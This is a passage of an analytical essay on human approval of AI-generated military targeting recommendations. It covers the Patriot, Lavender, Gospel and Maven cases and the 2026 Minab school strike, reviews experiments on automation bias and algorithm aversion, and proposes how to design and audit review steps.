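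The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, concluded in 2005 that Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that its operators had been trained to trust the software. It also pointed out that with about 41,000 coalition flights and 60 batteries, Patriot radars could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very unlikely mistake was liable to happen. In the Tornado case, the Patriot crew can fairly be described as deferring to the machine, but the army had taught its crews to do so.

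### Gospel, Lavender and the time for each review

After the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, Israel's army used two systems to find targets in Gaza faster. Gospel recommends buildings and other structures as targets, and Lavender helps identify people. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of the general staff, has said that the army used to produce about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that a machine produced 100 a day during the 2021 war.

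In April 2024 the Israeli magazines +972 and Local Call published accounts from six unnamed intelligence officers. The officers said Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. One said he had spent about 20 seconds on each name before authorising a strike, mostly to make sure the target was a man. According to the magazines, the army approved the use of Lavender's lists after staff checked several hundred names by hand and found about 90 per cent of them correct.

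The army denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people it could attack, and said that analysts had to examine each target independently and verify that it met the legal definitions. Kahn and colleagues describe Lavender and Gospel as generating targeting recommendations, but they consider the reports of reviews lasting seconds "likely incorrect". They think Lavender's use reflected the confidence levels commanders had accepted. They say this in a footnote, based on one newspaper report, and don't discuss the wider controversy.

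The army has not published timestamped logs, which could settle how long the reviews took. The two accounts may also describe different units or different weeks. If the officer's account is accurate, he could reject a woman whom the software had mistaken for a man, but 20 seconds did not give him time to catch the most important error, a man wrongly identified as a militant. If the 90 per cent figure held for all 37,000 names, about 3,700 of them would have been wrong, though being listed did not mean that a strike followed.

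Staffing shows whether a claim about careful review is plausible. Suppose three reviewers each work a 12-hour shift without a break, and each recommendation needs only one of them:

3 × 12 × 60 = 2,160 minutes of review

With 100 recommendations in a shift, the three reviewers have 21.6 minutes for each, and with 1,000 they have 2.2 minutes. If two reviewers must separately examine each of the 1,000, each review can last a little over a minute. At 20 seconds per recommendation, the three could review 6,480 in a shift. Keeping 21.6 minutes for each of 1,000 recommendations would require 30 reviewers.

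These are averages, and a sensible team would spend seconds on a tank in open desert and an hour on a family house. But an hour spent on one house uses up the time for 27 other recommendations at the faster rate. Replacing people with software can also remove checks on targets. Kahn and colleagues note that before 2026, the 18th Airborne Corps used Maven with 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 staff in the 2003 Iraq war. Many of those 2,000 presumably moved data, which software does better, but some may also have been able to notice that a target looked wrong.

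### AI-assisted targeting in Iran and the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American war in Iran, missiles hit Shajarah Tayyebeh Elementary School in the southern city of Minab during lessons. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) reports more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. Drop Site News, whose reporter spoke to NPR in WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026), counted at least 156 dead, including 120 children and 26 teachers.

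Several findings are well supported. NPR has confirmed that a preliminary Pentagon investigation held the United States responsible, although Washington has not publicly accepted responsibility. Commercial satellite images show that by 2017 the school was walled off from the neighbouring base of the Revolutionary Guard, Iran's most powerful military force, and the two had separate entrances. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls and a football pitch. In September a UN fact-finding mission concluded that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target, and that this failure "went beyond negligence". It also found reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard of proof than a criminal court would apply.

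What happened inside the targeting process is less certain, because the account comes from unnamed officials who took part in the Pentagon's full investigation and told the Los Angeles Times that they could not share everything. According to them, the site was still classified as a Revolutionary Guard facility when it went into Maven with other potential targets, and it came out among the recommended targets for the first day. Bloomberg reported that an analyst had noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 but logged them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. The officials also said that some Central Command staff relied too heavily on Maven's AI and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, though the officials could not explain why anyone expected that.

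Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. The officials' account is compatible with that, because the classification was wrong before anyone entered it into Maven, and a planner with a paper list could have made the same mistake. The officials describe people wrongly taking the lack of a warning from the software as reassurance, which is a form of automation bias, but they have not shown that this decided the outcome. It is also not public whether an algorithm ranked the school or people had already placed it high on the list. The available evidence does not show that AI caused the strike.

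More software might even have prevented it. Palantir has since added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work says it has already caught some. Targeting experts quoted by NDTV suggest automatically checking targets against public sites such as Google Maps and having a person review any mismatch.

How long anyone spent reviewing the school is unknown. Planners had selected the first day's 1,000 or more targets beforehand, so dividing 24 hours by 1,000 would not give the review time per target. The officials said that much of the work of preparing target lists took several minutes with Maven, when it used to take staff hours, and that the demand for an overwhelming first assault left less time to finalise targets.

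Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth had dismantled most of the Pentagon's units for preventing civilian harm, and Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. Nobody from the team reviewed the school, partly because commanders had chosen not to involve the team in planning and its review, though it had become routine, was not mandatory. At 21.6 minutes per target, one person working 12-hour shifts would need 30 days to examine 1,000 targets, and ten people would need three days. The review normally included mapping the civilian surroundings, which might have drawn attention to the football pitch, but it remains unclear whether it would have raised doubts about the site.

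There may have been one more chance to intervene after the first missile. Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* (2026) carries a report of two strikes about 40 minutes apart, which would have been long enough for someone to assess the first and perhaps stop the second. But a teacher told Drop Site that the explosions came in quick succession, and Stewart and Ali's *Pentagon believes U.S. struck Iran girls elementary school, killing 150* reports that the munitions consultant N.R. Jenzen-Jones judged from images that the strikes on the school and the base were simultaneous or nearly so. If they are right, there was no time to intervene between strikes.

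The last person who could realistically have changed the outcome was therefore probably an analyst or targeting officer who might have opened a recent image before the launch. A launch crew given only coordinates would have had little to check. The easiest correction would have been to pass along the 2019 note. The Pentagon's report may show who looked at what, and officials have said for months that it is nearly complete. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that advisers to Hegseth wanted to withhold it until after the elections, and the Pentagon does not appear to have released it since. Both chambers of Congress have drafted provisions to force its release.

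### Decisions made before the approval

In all four cases, people who were not present at the approval had already made choices that settled much of the outcome. The most technical of these choices is the threshold, the score above which software reports something as a target. Suppose a program scores each person in a population on how likely they are to be a fighter. With a strict threshold it lists 500 people, 5 per cent of whom are not fighters, and with a looser one it lists 2,000, 20 per cent of whom are not. In either case, three reviewers working a 12-hour shift catch half of the errors.

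| | Strict threshold | Loose threshold |
|---|---|---|
| People listed | 500 | 2,000 |
| Wrongly listed | 25 | 400 |
| Time for each review | 4.3 minutes | 65 seconds |
| Wrongly approved, if reviewers catch half | 12 or 13 | 200 |

In the invented figures, changing the threshold multiplies wrongful approvals by 16, although the reviewers are just as good as before. To cancel out the change, they would have to catch about 97 per cent of the errors in a quarter of the time. So the explanation that Kahn and colleagues prefer for Lavender, that commanders accepted certain confidence levels, is not especially reassuring, because it moves the decision from the reviewer to whoever chose the level.

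Target categories are defined even earlier. The Patriot crew could not question a definition of "anti-radiation missile" broad enough to include a returning Tornado. One source for the Lavender story objected that the system's training data had included employees of the Hamas-run internal security ministry, whom he did not regard as militants. If he was right, a reviewer could confirm that a man closely matched the profile and still approve killing a civilian. On the Vincennes, operators labeled the airliner "unknown, assumed enemy" as it flew out over the water, before anyone had mentioned an F-14, and from then on the crew needed evidence that it was harmless.

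Commanders may also decide in advance how many civilian deaths to accept. The officers who spoke to +972 and Local Call said that early in the war the army allowed 15 or 20 for each junior militant, and sometimes more than 100 for a senior commander. The army denied carrying out strikes expected to cause excessive harm. In December 2024 the New York Times reported an order of 7 October 2023 that let mid-ranking officers approve strikes endangering up to 20 civilians. Under that limit, a hundred approvals could permit up to 2,000 civilian deaths without anyone breaking the rule, compared with 500 under a limit of 5. Actual deaths may be far lower, or higher if the estimates are poor. The law requires a judgement on proportionality for each attack, but an officer with 20 seconds to decide will probably treat any estimate below the limit as proportionate.

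Decisions about staffing and deadlines belong on the same list. Whoever demanded an overwhelming first day in Iran, and whoever cut Central Command's civilian-harm team to one person, affected how much scrutiny each target received, even if neither had heard of Minab.

These earlier decisions can be as sound as later ones. A commander choosing a threshold in peacetime has weeks to study test results and take legal advice, time that Rogers and the Patriot crew did not have. But she decides without seeing any particular house or aircraft, so someone must still check the facts of each attack. Her decision also needs its own record of who set the value, on what evidence and when it changed. If a requirement covers only the final approval, someone can quadruple the number of people on a target list overnight by changing the threshold, and no one has to sign for the change.

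## How far people defer to machine recommendations

Some of the software's recommendations will be wrong however carefully a commander sets the threshold, and human approval helps only if the reviewer rejects the wrong ones. Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. People make a commission error when they act on a wrong recommendation without checking it, or despite information that contradicts it. They make an omission error when they miss something because the machine didn't flag it.

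Suppose software labels a clinic as a barracks. An operator makes a commission error if she approves the strike even though a recent photograph on her screen shows ambulances outside. She makes an omission error if the software draws boxes around two army lorries in a video and she overlooks the unmarked bus behind them. An approval step offers little protection against omission errors because nothing on the screen prompts her to look for the bus.

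Algorithm aversion is the opposite failing, and an army that worries only about automation bias may end up with operators who ignore correct warnings.

### Agreement rates and catch rates

How often operators agree with their software is easy to measure, but it is a poor guide to how well they review its recommendations. Suppose a program makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong. A reviewer rejects 20 of the wrong ones and 10 of the 900 correct ones. Her agreement rate is 97 per cent, but she has caught only 20 per cent of the errors. Of the 970 recommendations she approves, 80 are wrong, so her review reduces the error rate only from 10 per cent to 8.2 per cent.

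Three other reviewers could look at the same 1,000 recommendations with different results.

| Reviewer | Wrong ones rejected, of 100 | Correct ones rejected, of 900 | Agreement rate | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The reviewer above | 20 | 10 | 97% | 20% |
| Someone who rejects 30 at random | 3 | 27 | 97% | 3% |
| Someone who makes no mistakes | 100 | 0 | 90% | 100% |
| Someone who distrusts the program | 80 | 320 | 60% | 80% |

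The person rejecting at random has the same agreement rate as the reviewer who is trying to catch mistakes, and the perfect reviewer agrees less often than either of them. If the program had made only 30 mistakes, however, an agreement rate of 97 per cent could have meant that the reviewer caught every one. Interpreting the agreement rate requires knowing how many recommendations were wrong, which nobody knows during a war.

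Any report of the catch rate should also give the share of correct recommendations that the reviewer rejects. The distrustful reviewer catches four times as many errors as the first reviewer, but rejects more than a third of the correct recommendations. In air defence, some of those would have been accurate warnings of incoming missiles.

Neither figure covers omission errors, because a list of recommendations doesn't include what the program missed. To measure these errors, a tester has to know what was in the images and count how many of the program's misses the operator noticed.

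### The flight-simulator experiments

In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published an early test of both kinds of error. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes the experiment in detail, along with four others.

Eighty undergraduates each flew eight short simulated flights. Their main task was to keep the symbol for their aircraft on a moving circle with a joystick. They also had to press a button whenever a gauge entered a red zone or the aircraft passed a marker on the map. Half the students had a computerised aid that announced these events and told them what to press. Across 100 events, it failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction at six others. The experimenters had told the students that the aid could fail but that the gauges and the map were always right.

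Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while those without it missed 0.18. The students with the aid also obeyed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, so they caught about 35 per cent. Nearly a quarter of these students obeyed all six.

The students with the aid did better overall, although Aviation Today's *safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) presented the results as a warning about the design of modern cockpits. Students with the aid responded correctly to an average of 88.67 events out of 100, compared with 83.68 for those without it. These averages imply that the aid gained its users about 11 correct responses on the 88 events where it worked and lost them about six on the 12 where it failed.

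Whether the aid is worth using depends on how much harm each kind of error does. If the errors it caused had been twice as harmful as those it prevented, the students would have been slightly better off without it. A targeting cell has to weigh the missile launchers its analysts would overlook without software against the clinics they would bomb only because of it.

The students weren't pilots and faced no consequences for pressing the wrong button. An aid that failed 12 times in 100 would also soon be removed from a real cockpit. The experiment's strength is its comparison group, which faced the same events with the same joystick and noticed nearly all of them.

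### Why people follow the machine

Both groups in that comparison were equally busy, so workload alone can't explain omission errors, though it may still be a condition for them. In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), a review of the research, the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that people monitor a machine less closely when other tasks compete for their attention, and that this happens to experts as well as novices and doesn't go away with practice. On their account, people shift attention from a machine that seems to be working to tasks that need it more, which is usually sensible and becomes a mistake only when the machine fails. The review covers experiments with different tasks and error rates, so it is a better guide to when people defer than to how often.

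Commission errors are harder to explain by attention alone. Someone who obeys a wrong instruction may have failed to look at the gauges, or may have looked and disbelieved them. Skitka tried to separate these possibilities by giving 200 students written scenarios about an aircraft, a car and a nuclear reactor, in which a computer and the ordinary gauges disagreed. The scenarios stated what each source showed and how reliable it was. Given this information, the students had no general preference for the computer. On a scale from −1 (always follow the gauges) to +1 (always follow the computer), their averages for the three scenarios were 0.01, −0.01 and 0.04.

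She inferred that people in the simulator obeyed wrong instructions mainly because they didn't check them. This is plausible, and it would be good news, since a screen can put the contradictory evidence where the operator will see it. But the written scenarios also removed the joystick, the clock and the long run of correct instructions. In the simulator, any of these might have led someone to discount a gauge they had seen.

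Students in the scenarios also showed a preference for action. In the reactor scenario, they tended to follow whichever source recommended an emergency shutdown. The average score was 0.36 when that source was the computer and −0.38 when it was the gauges. The tendency was stronger when failing to act might have released radioactivity. Since the simulator's aid typically told students to press something, some of their commission errors may have come more from wanting to act than from trusting computers. A crew that saw a missile symbol on the screen but no other sign of a missile would feel a similar urge to act.

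Another proposed cause is the trust people learn from a machine that is usually correct. A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, reported that people made significantly more errors with automation that was constantly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. Better software can therefore lead its reviewers to relax and catch a smaller share of its mistakes. If a program's mistakes fall from 100 to 80 in every 1,000 recommendations, but its reviewers' catch rate falls from 50 to 30 per cent, 56 mistakes get through instead of 50.

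However, people can defer to a machine even when they underrate it. The simulator's aid announced 94 per cent of events, but its users thought on average that it had announced about 81 per cent. They underestimated the accuracy of its instructions by a similar amount, yet still obeyed most of the wrong ones. Students who thought the aid gave more wrong instructions made fewer errors, according to the correlations Skitka reports, although her discussion states the reverse.

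A machine can also change the standard by which people judge its work. In the last of three experiments in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, people classified images with help from an AI that made a systematic error. When they later worked without the AI, they kept making the same error, and it did not fade over successive trials. They also extended it to ambiguous images that had no right answer. An analyst who has worked with a program for months may therefore no longer be an independent check on it, even when reviewing a case without it.

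The evidence on diffused responsibility is mixed. Students who agreed that the aid let them off-load responsibility, or that it made them more accurate, made more errors of both kinds, with correlations between 0.44 and 0.66. But they answered those questions after the flights and may have been rationalising their own behaviour. In a separate experiment with 144 students, half the crews had a co-pilot who shared responsibility for monitoring, and these pairs made about as many errors as people flying alone. Perhaps the benefit of a second person monitoring was offset by the effect of sharing responsibility. The co-pilots also had to work through 75 multiplication problems, which probably distracted them from monitoring.

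The same experiment suggests that teaching people about these errors can help them resist wrong instructions somewhat. Across all the crews, participants obeyed an average of 3.25 of six wrong instructions. Those taught about commission and omission errors obeyed 2.59, while those with ordinary training obeyed 3.84. Teaching people about the errors did not reduce omission errors.

### Simulated decisions to kill

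*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) used a simulated drone mission to test how far people defer to a machine when lives are at stake. Participants saw eight grey images in succession, each for 0.65 seconds. Four had a symbol for enemies and four had a symbol for civilians. One of the images then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say whether it had been marked as enemy or civilian.

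A humanoid robot then gave its opinion. In the first experiment, with 135 participants, it was either a life-size machine in the room or a projection on a screen. It said that it was programmed to process imagery, that it could make mistakes, and that the final decision was the participant's, but it actually agreed or disagreed at random. The participant then identified the target again and decided whether to fire a missile. The experimenters had reminded participants that errors could kill children so that they would take the task seriously.

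When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their identification in 58.3 per cent of cases. Their accuracy fell from 72.1 per cent initially to 53.8 per cent after the robot disagreed. The robot's physical presence made no difference. In a second experiment, which used virtual robots that varied in how human they looked, participants trusted the most human-looking robot only modestly more than the least human-looking one.

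The published averages allow a rough estimate of how often participants rejected the robot's wrong advice. Since the robot disagreed at random, participants were presumably right as often before it disagreed as before it agreed. If so, when it disagreed, people who had been right gave up the correct answer about 53 per cent of the time, while people who had been wrong changed their answer about 72 per cent of the time, so they had some sense of when they were mistaken. But the robot also gave wrong advice whenever it agreed with a participant's mistake, and people almost never changed an answer it agreed with. Counting these cases, participants rejected only about a third of the robot's wrong advice.

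Participants who kept their answer after the robot agreed reported 16 per cent more confidence. This suggests a limit to asking reviewers for their own opinion before showing them the machine's. The practice helps when the two disagree, but when both make the same mistake, as they may if they are looking at the same blurred image, the machine's agreement only makes the reviewer more confident.

People who switched to the robot's answer had an average confidence of about 49 out of 100 before switching and 48 afterwards. Those who kept their own answer had started at 66. Uncertainty seems to have led people to adopt the robot's answer without resolving their doubts.

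The word "overtrust" in the title fairly describes the results, but it is less fair as a criticism of the participants. They couldn't know that the advice was random, they received no feedback, and they were unsure of what they had seen, so listening to a second opinion wasn't obviously foolish. Neither experiment included a human adviser, and a person in the same room might have been just as persuasive. Holbrook and colleagues also state that they did not intend the task to model how armed forces identify targets.

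### Nine countries and one military academy

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, did include human advisers. They surveyed 1,000 adults in each of nine countries: Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. The samples represented all adults except in Russia and China, where they represented city dwellers.

Respondents used the shape of the wings and tail to decide whether pictured aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an enemy. After five practice pictures, they judged ten more, with 10 or 7 seconds for each. In most cases they then received advice from an AI or a human analyst, which was right or wrong at random. The survey described the adviser as either extensively tested or still undergoing testing. Respondents could then change their answer.

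Horowitz and Kahn report that reliance on AI varied, as they had expected, with what people knew about it. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice, those with a little experience relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those with the most experience. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

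If that is right, a short introductory course on AI could make operators worse. But the survey provides little evidence about real experts. Kahn and colleagues report that only 25 of the 9,000 respondents answered the survey's AI knowledge questions correctly, and those questions made up a fifth of the index of AI background. The rest of the index measured respondents' familiarity with AI and how much they had used it.

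Horowitz and Kahn argued that they could survey the general public because there was no reason to think military personnel would perform such a task differently. Kahn and colleagues tested this assumption in May 2025 by giving the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. They compared the cadets with the 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university.

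The cadets deferred less than the public. In the easier trials, where respondents could check the answer against a guide, cadets followed wrong AI advice 3.9 per cent of the time and the public 9.0 per cent. Both figures are low partly because the totals seem to include trials in which the advice was right. A statistical model restricted to wrong advice gives 8.3 per cent for the cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public.

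The model counts automation bias only when people changed their answer to match wrong advice. A cadet who misidentified an aircraft and then heard the AI agree had no answer to change, so the model does not count her acceptance of the advice. As in the drone simulation, mistakes shared by the person and the AI go uncaught, but here the figures also omit them. The cadets' catch rate therefore cannot be taken to be about 92 per cent.

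The public sample also got only 52 per cent of the practice pictures right, barely better than the roughly 50 per cent expected from guessing between two answers. The cadets got 77 per cent. Many members of the public who changed their answers may therefore have been giving up little more than a guess. But the difference between the groups remains after adjusting for practice scores, so skill at the task probably isn't the whole reason for it.

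Kahn and colleagues tentatively credit West Point's military and AI training for the gap between the samples. The cadets did know more about AI, but in the same model a person's AI background made no measurable difference, so the gap must come largely from something else. Possible explanations are military training, how cadets are selected, the small course bonus they earned for taking part, and the three years between the two surveys.

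Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the survey described the adviser as extensively tested. Whether the adviser was an AI or a person made almost no difference. The advice was right or wrong at random regardless of the description, so the label carried no information. It is reasonable to pay attention to testing, but a crew that has learned to rely on test results may follow a bad program if somebody labels it as well tested.

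### Evidence of algorithm aversion

Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 per cent of trials and the public in 45.1 per cent. They conclude that aversion was far more common than automation bias in both groups, which would mean that armies are worrying about the wrong problem.

The figures are less striking than they look, because "rejecting" here means keeping one's original answer. The 236 cadets did five easier trials each, and four-ninths of all trials came with AI advice, so about 524 easier trials should have included it. The analysis covers 516. The paper describes a test limited to advice that contradicted the first answer, but the analysis seems to include nearly every easier trial with AI advice, even those in which the AI agreed with a cadet who was already right. Cadets who kept a correct answer after the AI confirmed it would then be counted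 as rejecting its advice. The paper acknowledges that its measure can't distinguish distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own judgement.

Comparing the AI with the human analyst is more informative, because people who specifically distrusted machines would have changed their answers more often for the analyst. Both groups changed them slightly more often for the AI, but the difference was not statistically significant. There was little sign of aversion to machines in this task, at least among young people with some university education.

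Aversion to machine advice is clearer when the question is moral. *Robots in the moral loop*, a 2025 field study of military dilemmas, compared people advised by a robot with people advised by a human. Those advised by the robot often doubted that it had any moral standing. "I do not trust the morals of a computer," one wrote. Another thought it was useful for intelligence but not for advice. Some agreed with its recommendation but still refused to give it credit, and none mentioned following it blindly.

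These are people's own accounts of their reasons, and someone who deferred without thinking is unlikely to say so. Still, the contrast with the aircraft task suggests that people defer more readily to a machine when it identifies something than when it advises them on what they ought to do. Targeting software rarely presents its output as moral advice. An estimate of 14 civilian deaths looks like a fact, and so does a high place in a ranked list, though ranking people for attack involves value judgements. Operators may therefore accept these outputs even if they would resist a robot's opinion about a moral dilemma.

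People also turn against machines they have seen fail. Horowitz and Kahn cite earlier research in which distrust rose after a failure even when the system was normally very reliable. Such distrust counts as aversion only if the system is better than the alternative. The analysts who stopped using Maven's first algorithms in Somalia had good reason to, because those algorithms marked everything.

Self-confidence also affects how much people defer. In a 2022 study by Leah Chong and colleagues, people with low self-confidence relied more on an AI, while people with high self-confidence could reject its input unfairly. The participants who held out against the robot in the drone simulation had likewise been surer of their first answer. During a single shift, an operator could therefore defer to software on a blurred image and overrule it on a type of vehicle she believes she knows well.

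Operators can accept bad recommendations or reject good ones, and Kahn and colleagues point out that reducing one tendency doesn't automatically reduce the other. Training that makes operators more suspicious of every recommendation might help them catch more bad ones but also lead them to discard more good ones. An evaluation that measured only one of these effects would make the training look like either a great success or a serious failure.

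### How far the results apply to trained crews

Kahn and colleagues describe their work as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population, which consisted of students. They also mention surveys of military samples by Paul Lushenko, who found that respondents trusted AI in theory but held conservative views about how the military should use and oversee it. Those surveys measured attitudes rather than behavior, and the students in the flight simulator obeyed their aid even though they too had modest opinions of it.

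Professional experience reduces deference to machines in some settings but does not eliminate it. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues found in 2023 that wrong suggestions from a computer made radiologists at every level of experience less accurate at reading mammograms, though the least experienced seemed most likely to follow them. In one study, Mosier and colleagues found that more experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors, in which people miss problems that the automation fails to flag. Perhaps a long career with reliable equipment teaches people to stop looking for such problems.

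Some features of the experiments probably exaggerate how much a trained crew would defer. The participants had minutes of practice instead of months, members of the public could barely identify the aircraft, and nobody would face an inquiry for a wrong answer. People might also be more careful when real lives are at stake. Even in the simulation, participants were less willing to change "civilian" to "enemy" than "enemy" to "civilian".

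Other features of the experiments make their results too reassuring. In the flight simulator and the easier aircraft trials, the evidence needed to catch an error was on the screen, but an operator with 20 seconds and an unexplained name may have nothing to check the recommendation against. Neither the drone simulation nor the aircraft survey gave feedback during the main trials, so participants could not learn from experience that the adviser was usually right. A crew may see thousands of correct classifications before the first dangerous mistake, and its army may have taught it to trust them, as happened with the Patriot batteries. Two experiments with a military theme, the drone simulation and the aircraft survey, tested only commission errors. Researchers have largely not measured how often soldiers miss what their software fails to flag.

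Some of these differences would raise the catch rate in an operations room and others would lower it, and nobody knows by how much, so the rates from these experiments can't be assumed to hold there. The experiments are still good evidence that people can catch very few of a machine's errors even when they know it is fallible and have been told that the decision is theirs. Until an army has tested its own operators, these results give it no reason to assume they would do better.

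Kahn and colleagues recommend repeating their experiment with non-commissioned officers, other branches of the armed forces, and mid- and late-career officers. A more realistic study would have serving crews work full shifts with software that is right 99% of the time. This would take a long time, because a crew handling 500 recommendations in a shift would see only about five wrong ones, and whether it caught two or four of them could easily be luck.

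## How to build and test an approval step

An armed force can set up decisions so that reviewers are more likely to catch wrong recommendations, and it can plant mistakes to measure how well they do. Very little of the evidence on either method comes from soldiers. Most of the experiments used students, pilots, airport screeners or paid volunteers, so their results justify trying a remedy and then checking whether it works on a real crew.

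### Defining the decision and its owner

The written procedure should first state what the reviewer is deciding. "Approve the target" could mean confirming that a building stands at the given coordinates, that the man inside it is a fighter, or that the expected civilian harm is acceptable. A reviewer who thinks she is only confirming the building's location may not check whether the man is a fighter.

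People who don't know what to review may try to review everything. In the workshops described in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), participants had to oversee an AI that graded students' tests, and most began by regrading all the tests themselves. Regrading everything is thorough, but it uses up the time the AI was supposed to save. Some participants proposed concentrating on borderline grades, unusual answers and tests with zero or full marks, where they expected the AI to do worse. A targeting cell could give a full review to every proposed strike on a house and a quick one to a strike on a tank in open desert. Since reviewers are only guessing where the software fails, they should also fully review a random sample of the easy cases.

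One named person should own each decision. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, provide a template for recording who oversees an AI system, what they may do and how they pass on a problem. When the researchers filled it in for a hiring system, they found that two people were formally responsible for oversight, so each might leave the job to the other. They also tried the template on air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis, but not on weapons. They tested whether it was practical and didn't measure whether it reduced errors. They warn that badly designed oversight can leave a person responsible for harm she can't prevent. The owner of a strike decision must therefore be able to stop the strike, and needs someone to call when she has a doubt she can't resolve.

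### Information, sources and time

The reviewer needs evidence that would look different if the machine were wrong. The Patriot crew's transponder query gave them no such evidence, but a recent photograph of the school in Minab would have shown a football pitch. For each kind of target, the drafter should list the likely mistakes and name a source that could expose each one. Two reports that draw on the same old database entry count as one source.

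Gaube and colleagues point out that the information must be available and that the reviewer must notice it and interpret it correctly. A photograph in a system she can't open is unavailable, and she will probably miss one three menus deep. Meeting the U.S. Department of Defense's rules on clear weapon interfaces is not enough, because a reviewer can understand her screen perfectly and still have nothing to check it against.

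The minimum review time should be based on how long the checks take. Testers can time trained reviewers as they open the latest image, read the civilian-harm estimate and compare both with the recommendation. If nearly all of them need four minutes, a 20-second approval can't have included those checks. Software can lock the approve button until four minutes have passed, but it can't ensure that the reviewer spends that time on the checks.

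### Refusals and deadlines

Refusing should take no more effort than approving and should not harm the reviewer. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that overriding the machine not hurt reviewers' careers where managers measure throughput. Gaube and colleagues are also concerned about productivity targets that reward fast acceptance. The Tech Policy Press commentary *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* argues that accepting the output becomes the rational choice in such workplaces, because the downsides of questioning it outweigh the apparent benefits.

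These are arguments about organisations, not experimental results, but they take little effort to act on. A commander who praises crews for the number of targets they approve could instead praise them for the number of reviews they complete. A superior who overrules a refusal should record why and take responsibility for the decision. Some reviewers will then refuse lawful targets out of caution, and the records should show how often.

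The procedure must also say what happens if time runs out before the reviewer decides. A planned strike on a house should not go ahead without approval. On a ship under missile attack, waiting could kill the crew, so the captain might authorise the defences beforehand to fire at objects with a certain speed and course unless someone stops them. Either default can be reasonable, but someone has to choose it in advance and tell the operators. If the system switches to acting without approval when the queue gets long, the operator goes from being in the loop (approving each action) to on the loop (only able to intervene) when she is busiest.

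Approvals should expire too. If the launcher isn't ready until 40 minutes after the approval, somebody needs to look at the house again.

### Workload, reasons and results

The minimum time determines how many recommendations a cell can handle. Suppose a full review takes 10 minutes and three reviewers can each spend 8 hours of a 12-hour shift on reviews:

3 × 8 × 60 ÷ 10 = 144 reviews

If the software nominates 500 targets, 356 of them must wait. Without the cap, each review would get less than three minutes, whatever the written minimum. With the cap, some valid targets will escape. A commander who finds this unacceptable can add reviewers or make the software's threshold stricter, and either is better than letting reviews get shorter without anyone deciding to shorten them.

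*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends requiring reviewers to give a written reason whether they agree or disagree with the machine. If only refusals need a reason, approving is less work. A useful reason names the evidence, such as "three launchers in this morning's image", while "target confirmed" just repeats the approval. Reviewers in a hurry will paste in stock phrases, so the form should be short, and the system should save each reason with a record of what was on the screen.

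Someone outside the cell should then compare a random sample of approvals with what the strikes hit. Reviewing only refusals and known disasters would miss the bad approvals nobody has noticed. The comparison will catch strikes on the wrong building more reliably than strikes on the wrong person, since an image of rubble seldom shows who was inside. The audit also has to continue after the first few months, because approvers' behaviour may change. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites research by Stevenson (2018) in which Kentucky judges changed their decisions in response to a risk-assessment tool but later drifted back towards their old habits.

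### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

A reviewer who answers first can compare that answer with the machine's. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested "cognitive forcing functions", features that make people think before they accept an AI's recommendation. These reduced over-reliance significantly more than explanations did. *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024) lists the main versions: the user decides before seeing the recommendation, has to wait for it, or sees it only on request.

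Users gave the lowest ratings to the versions that worked best, so an army that lets its operators choose their favourite interface might end up with the least protective one. People who enjoy effortful thinking also benefited more than others. Some operators would presumably type in any answer just to see the machine's.

Those experiments were civilian. Participants in Holbrook and colleagues' drone simulation also judged first but still often deferred to the robot, perhaps because they could not look again at the symbols they were trying to remember. A first judgement is probably easier to defend when the evidence stays on the screen. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti that found the most effective designs promote critical engagement and independent verification. A first judgement alone provides only part of that.

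Having people judge before they see the software's answer suits some decisions better than others. An analyst can look at a picture and identify a building before the software labels it "barracks". But she can't form an opinion about a name that software has picked from a list of thousands unless the screen first shows her the evidence without the score. Judging first also takes time, and a crew with one minute to respond to a missile warning may not have enough.

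### Displaying uncertainty

Telling reviewers how confident the software is can make them trust it more. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), people made decisions first with plain AI advice and then with an added feature. Those whose added feature was the AI's confidence level relied on the AI significantly more, but seemed to have trouble relating that figure to its actual accuracy.

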